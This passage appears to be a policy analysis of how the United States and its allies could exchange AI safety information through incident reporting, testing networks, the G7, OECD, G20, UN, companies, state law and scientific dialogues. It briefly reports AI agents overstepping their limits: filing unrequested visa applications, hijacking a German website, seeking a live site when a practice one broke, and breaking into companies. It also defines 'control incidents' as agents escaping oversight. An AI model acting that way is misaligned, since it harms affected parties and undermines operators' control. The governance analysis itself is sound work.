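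*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and discussed no new laws or rules. The task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of building the reporting system, which is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Its 120 days end in mid-February 2027.

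The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) published more detailed advice. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits or escape human oversight. The visa applications would fit this definition, but a jailbreak would not, because a person causes it. The guidance also covers near-misses, which could easily have become incidents.

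These definitions supply part of what an international system would need, but the guidance leaves severity scores to later work, so there is still no agreed threshold for reporting. Descriptions of control incidents also differ. The NSA (2026), which helped write the guidance, describes them as having "real-world impacts", while the guidance includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company.

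### Whether allies could see the reports

Nothing published so far requires the US government to pass these reports to allies, but it could do so through the channels the NSA and CISA already use to exchange warnings about hacking with their counterparts in the Five Eyes countries. In May 2025 the two agencies published guidance on protecting AI data together with Australian, New Zealand and British agencies. The October guidance names only American authors, but it is public, so allied governments could adopt the same definitions.

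Allies have a direct interest in the reports. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists that summer's incidents, including one that Reuters reported in September, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. The American guidance advises developers to coordinate with affected parties, so the owner of such a website should hear from the company, but the German government might not.

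The main obstacle is that a candid report can be used as evidence against the company. Hoefer notes that it may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety team. Washington seems to have responded by softening its demand. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on a software company's news page, reports that in November the task force advised agencies to limit companies' liability for 12 months if they reported critical incidents voluntarily. This is a weak source for a change of this size. If it is accurate, companies have more reason to report incidents at home but less reason to want those reports sent abroad, because American advice on liability would not restrain the European Commission or a British court.

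Governments could avoid this problem by sharing the failure without the company's name. In a similar system, American pilots have for decades reported near-misses to NASA, which removes identifying details before the aviation regulator or anyone else can use the reports. A warning that agents tend to look for a live website when a practice one breaks would help testers in Tokyo or Ottawa even if they didn't know whose agent did it. Full reports with logs and names are much less likely to be shared across borders.

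For now, allies learn about most incidents when the public does. Anthropic reported the visa applications to the State Department on a Thursday and published an account of several incidents late on Friday, leaving out details of the government agencies involved.

### Signs of a softer line

Reuters, in an article carried by The Straits Times, interpreted the October decision to let British testers see new models again as a softer American stance on international safety work, and suggested that Trump's opposition to binding requirements was shifting too. That reading has some support, since the administration had been doing more at home than its speeches implied even before October. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August, weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies.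 The German Marshall Fund calls the nominally voluntary review of models before release "strident".

Most of the change concerns the safety of Americans and their government's own systems. The task force acted after an AI model had used a federal website. It justified the demand on national security grounds and promised that America would lead the world in the technology. Of these steps, only the decision about British testers clearly restored cooperation with an ally. Collecting incident reports gives Washington more to share, but it has not yet offered to share them with allies. The plans it has to settle by February would be an obvious place to make that offer.

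### The testing network

Washington could also leave NAAIMES, the network of government testing bodies, simply by no longer sending anyone. So far it has kept taking part, and CAISI hosted the network's meeting in San Diego in December 2025. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI participates to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to advocate for American interests.

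Participation gives the United States influence. The network's preliminary consensus on automated tests, published in February 2026, reflected much of CAISI's draft guidance. In July, members meeting in Seoul completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators, which builds on an American document. According to the AI Security Institute, the joint guidance covers how to choose tests that fit a question, how to keep results comparable between laboratories, and how to draw out everything a model can do. France's institute added advice that testers with little time or money should first ask what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a complete product rather than only the model inside it.

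The network has also run three joint tests, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The third tested AI agents, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among that test's subjects. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

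It is unclear whether Americans took part in the third exercise. The AI Security Institute names nine participants, not including the United States, but Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* counts ten countries. No American participant was listed for the second exercise either. The other members could therefore probably continue this kind of work without the United States. They would lose CAISI's knowledge of American models, and its departure might lead others to lose interest.

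NAAIMES cannot require a developer to hand over a model, and its guidance does not specify how bad a result must be to warrant delaying a release. China is not a member. The July plans included more guidance, particularly on agents, but no system for exchanging incident reports.

### The G7, the OECD and the G20

The United States cannot stop other G7 or G20 members from meeting, but both groups work by consensus, so it can block or weaken almost anything they want to publish on behalf of the whole group.

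The G7's main contribution to AI safety is still its 2023 code of conduct. The leaders' statement on AI at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025 was mostly about prosperity and helping small companies and governments adopt the technology. The leaders met at Evian, France, a year later, just after the United States had barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, and could not agree on a scheme for trusted partners. The United States will chair the G7 in 2027. It could revive that scheme, which suits its preference for working with selected partners, but it is unlikely to propose tougher rules.

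In February 2025 the OECD opened a framework through which companies report how they follow the code. They answer questions about, for example, how they identify risks, protect their systems and govern themselves. Twenty organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took part in the first round that spring. The reports make it easier to compare companies' practices, but they are voluntary and the OECD does not check whether they are true. The OECD also published a common format for describing AI incidents in 2025, with 29 items such as the type of harm and the system involved. Governments now lack a way to exchange incident reports, and they could use this format to do so.

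The Trump administration did not include the OECD on its list of 66 organisations to leave, although Trump had declared on his first day back in office that an OECD deal on company taxes had no force in the United States. If the United States did leave the OECD, American companies could still submit reports on AI to it, but they might stop if the White House disapproved.

The G20 has a wider membership, including China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the African Union. In 2019 its leaders, including Trump, endorsed AI principles based on the OECD's. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, and the others adopted a declaration without it. The United States then took over the presidency for 2026, excluded South Africa and made reducing the burden of regulation one of its themes. The December summit in Miami is unlikely to produce a strong text on AI safety.

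Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 is more promising. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants common global principles and standards for AI, and he would have both Washington and Beijing at the table. The two governments have already accepted the idea of warning each other about incidents, so agreeing on how to describe an incident might be a realistic first step. However, the G20 has no staff of its own and cannot make binding rules. The Johannesburg summit showed that it can issue a declaration without the United States, but such a declaration would be worth much less for a standard meant mainly for American developers.

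### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly has many more members than the G20 and can make most decisions without American consent. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both without a vote. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, so the US vote against their appointment in February 2026 did not bar American scientists from serving. Their task is to summarise evidence each year without telling governments what to do, and they may not cover military uses of AI.

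The Global Dialogue gives every government a place to discuss such evidence. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. Each should end with a summary by the chairs rather than a negotiated text, so governments can take part without making commitments. The Dialogue suits smaller countries with no seat in the G7 or NAAIMES, but it does not require anyone to test a model or report an accident.

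The Security Council can bind all UN members, but the United States is one of five countries with a veto. France pressed for the Council's meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, a day after Trump's speech to the General Assembly. There is no sign that the meeting led to a binding decision. Michael Kratsios had told the Council a year earlier that the United States rejected central control of AI by international bodies.

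Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will be in office for most of that year, and the United States can veto candidates for the job. The General Assembly could begin treaty talks by majority vote even if the United States objected. The United States could refuse to take part and withhold some of its contributions, which are supposed to make up 22% of the regular UN budget. A treaty negotiated without the United States could create a legal basis for incident reporting among the countries that joined, but it would not cover most frontier training.

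### American companies and foreign governments

American developers also deal with foreign governments directly. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum with the British government, and Anthropic signed one with Japan's testing institute. The memorandums are not binding, and the White House interrupted the British arrangement in September. An export control order would be an even more effective way to interrupt such arrangements, but also a more conspicuous one.

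Company promises have often favoured the home government. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that Anthropic had promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" when a model needed stronger protection than the company's basic level. It found no general framework at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents. The Paris Call, which Anthropic signed a year later, commits it to timely sharing with others but does not yet provide a mechanism for doing so.

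European law goes further. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines ranging from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, while Meta refused. The European Union therefore does not have to wait for Washington to share information about the harms the law covers. A model that files useless visa applications might not count as a serious incident, since the law covers serious harm to people, infrastructure, property or rights.

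To close this channel, Washington would have to persuade Brussels to change the law or not enforce it, or forbid companies to disclose the information, which would force them to choose between obeying American law and staying in the European market. American trade threats have not yet removed the disclosure requirements.

Developers may also admit more independent evaluators. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI called for placing them inside AI companies, and in September 2026 more than 100 people signed an open letter on the terms, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories asked that evaluators control what they publish, have no other significant business with the company and never receive payment that depends on their findings. Allied governments could use findings published on those terms without an agreement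 between governments. The company would still decide whom to admit, and the White House would probably object more readily to a foreign agency than to an American non-profit.

### American states and Congress

A president cannot repeal a state law such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers of frontier AI to publish safety frameworks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York has passed a similar law that requires incident reports within 72 hours. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out its law will affect how the rest of the world governs AI. That is plausible because the biggest developers have their headquarters in California, and other governments could most easily request a format those developers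 already use.

The California law does little for allies. It lets state officials forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. Most of its incident categories require death or injury, so it probably would not cover the visa applications. From 2027 the state's emergency office must publish an annual summary without company names. Allied testers could use it to learn which failures recur, though often long after the event.

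California may go further. Lawmakers there and dozens of governments abroad want mandatory audits of AI, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A British or Japanese evaluator could in principle learn from such audits or conduct them. But the US Constitution forbids states from making treaties, so California can offer foreign partners only informal arrangements.

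In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He would need judges or Congress to agree to remove them permanently, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI regulation.

Congress could do more for allies than any U.S. state. It could increase CAISI's small budget, turn the October demand for incident reports into law, and list the foreign agencies allowed to receive them. It could address the liability problem with a law like the one it passed in 2015, which protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about hacking threats. Such bills may get further from January 2027 because Trump's party has lost control of Congress, but he could veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress also cannot negotiate with other governments on the president's behalf.

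### Scientists

Scientific contacts are the hardest for the White House to close because they depend little on its support. Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report brings together about 100 experts and advisers chosen by some 30 governments, and Britain provides its secretariat. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. TIME reported that the United States did not back the second edition as it had the first, but American researchers still contributed to it. The report gives governments a common account of the evidence on misuse and loss of control, and deliberately recommends no policies.

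Participants in smaller meetings can be more outspoken. Researchers from China, the United States and other countries met in Shanghai in July 2025 for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and asked governments to agree on limits that others could verify. In Singapore that spring, researchers from 11 countries agreed on priorities for safety research. The Forum for Cooperation on AI is closer to government and brings together outside experts and officials from the United States and several of its allies. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) was the briefing for its session on 23 July 2026.

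Washington can make such meetings harder by refusing visas or keeping officials at home, but it cannot easily stop academics from talking. Academics mostly lack access to unreleased models, and they have no authority to exchange a confidential incident report or accept a limit on training. But they can work out what a verification system should look like before any government wants one.

The table lists the channels roughly in order, from the easiest for the White House to close to the hardest.

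| Channel | Research and testing | Common standards | Notice of serious incidents | Binding limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US incident reports | Could supply real cases for tests | Public definitions that others can adopt | To Washington; no agreed sharing with allies | None |
| NAAIMES | Shared methods and three joint tests | Guidance for evaluators | None | None |
| G7 and OECD | Little | Code of conduct and companies' own reports | A common format, not yet an exchange | None |
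| G20 | None | Possible under Britain in 2027 | Could endorse a shared definition | Could support talks, not conclude a treaty |
| UN | Yearly summary of evidence | Discussion among all members | None | Could negotiate a treaty, but not impose one on Washington |
| American companies | Access to models before release | Promises made at Seoul and Paris | Voluntary, except where European law requires it | None |
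| US states | Audits under discussion | Published safety frameworks | To state officials, with a public summary from 2027 | State law only |
| Scientific report and dialogues | Shared evidence and research priorities | Proposals | None | Proposals for limits and verification |
| Congress | Could fund CAISI | Could set national rules | Could require reports and allow sharing | Senate approval for a treaty |
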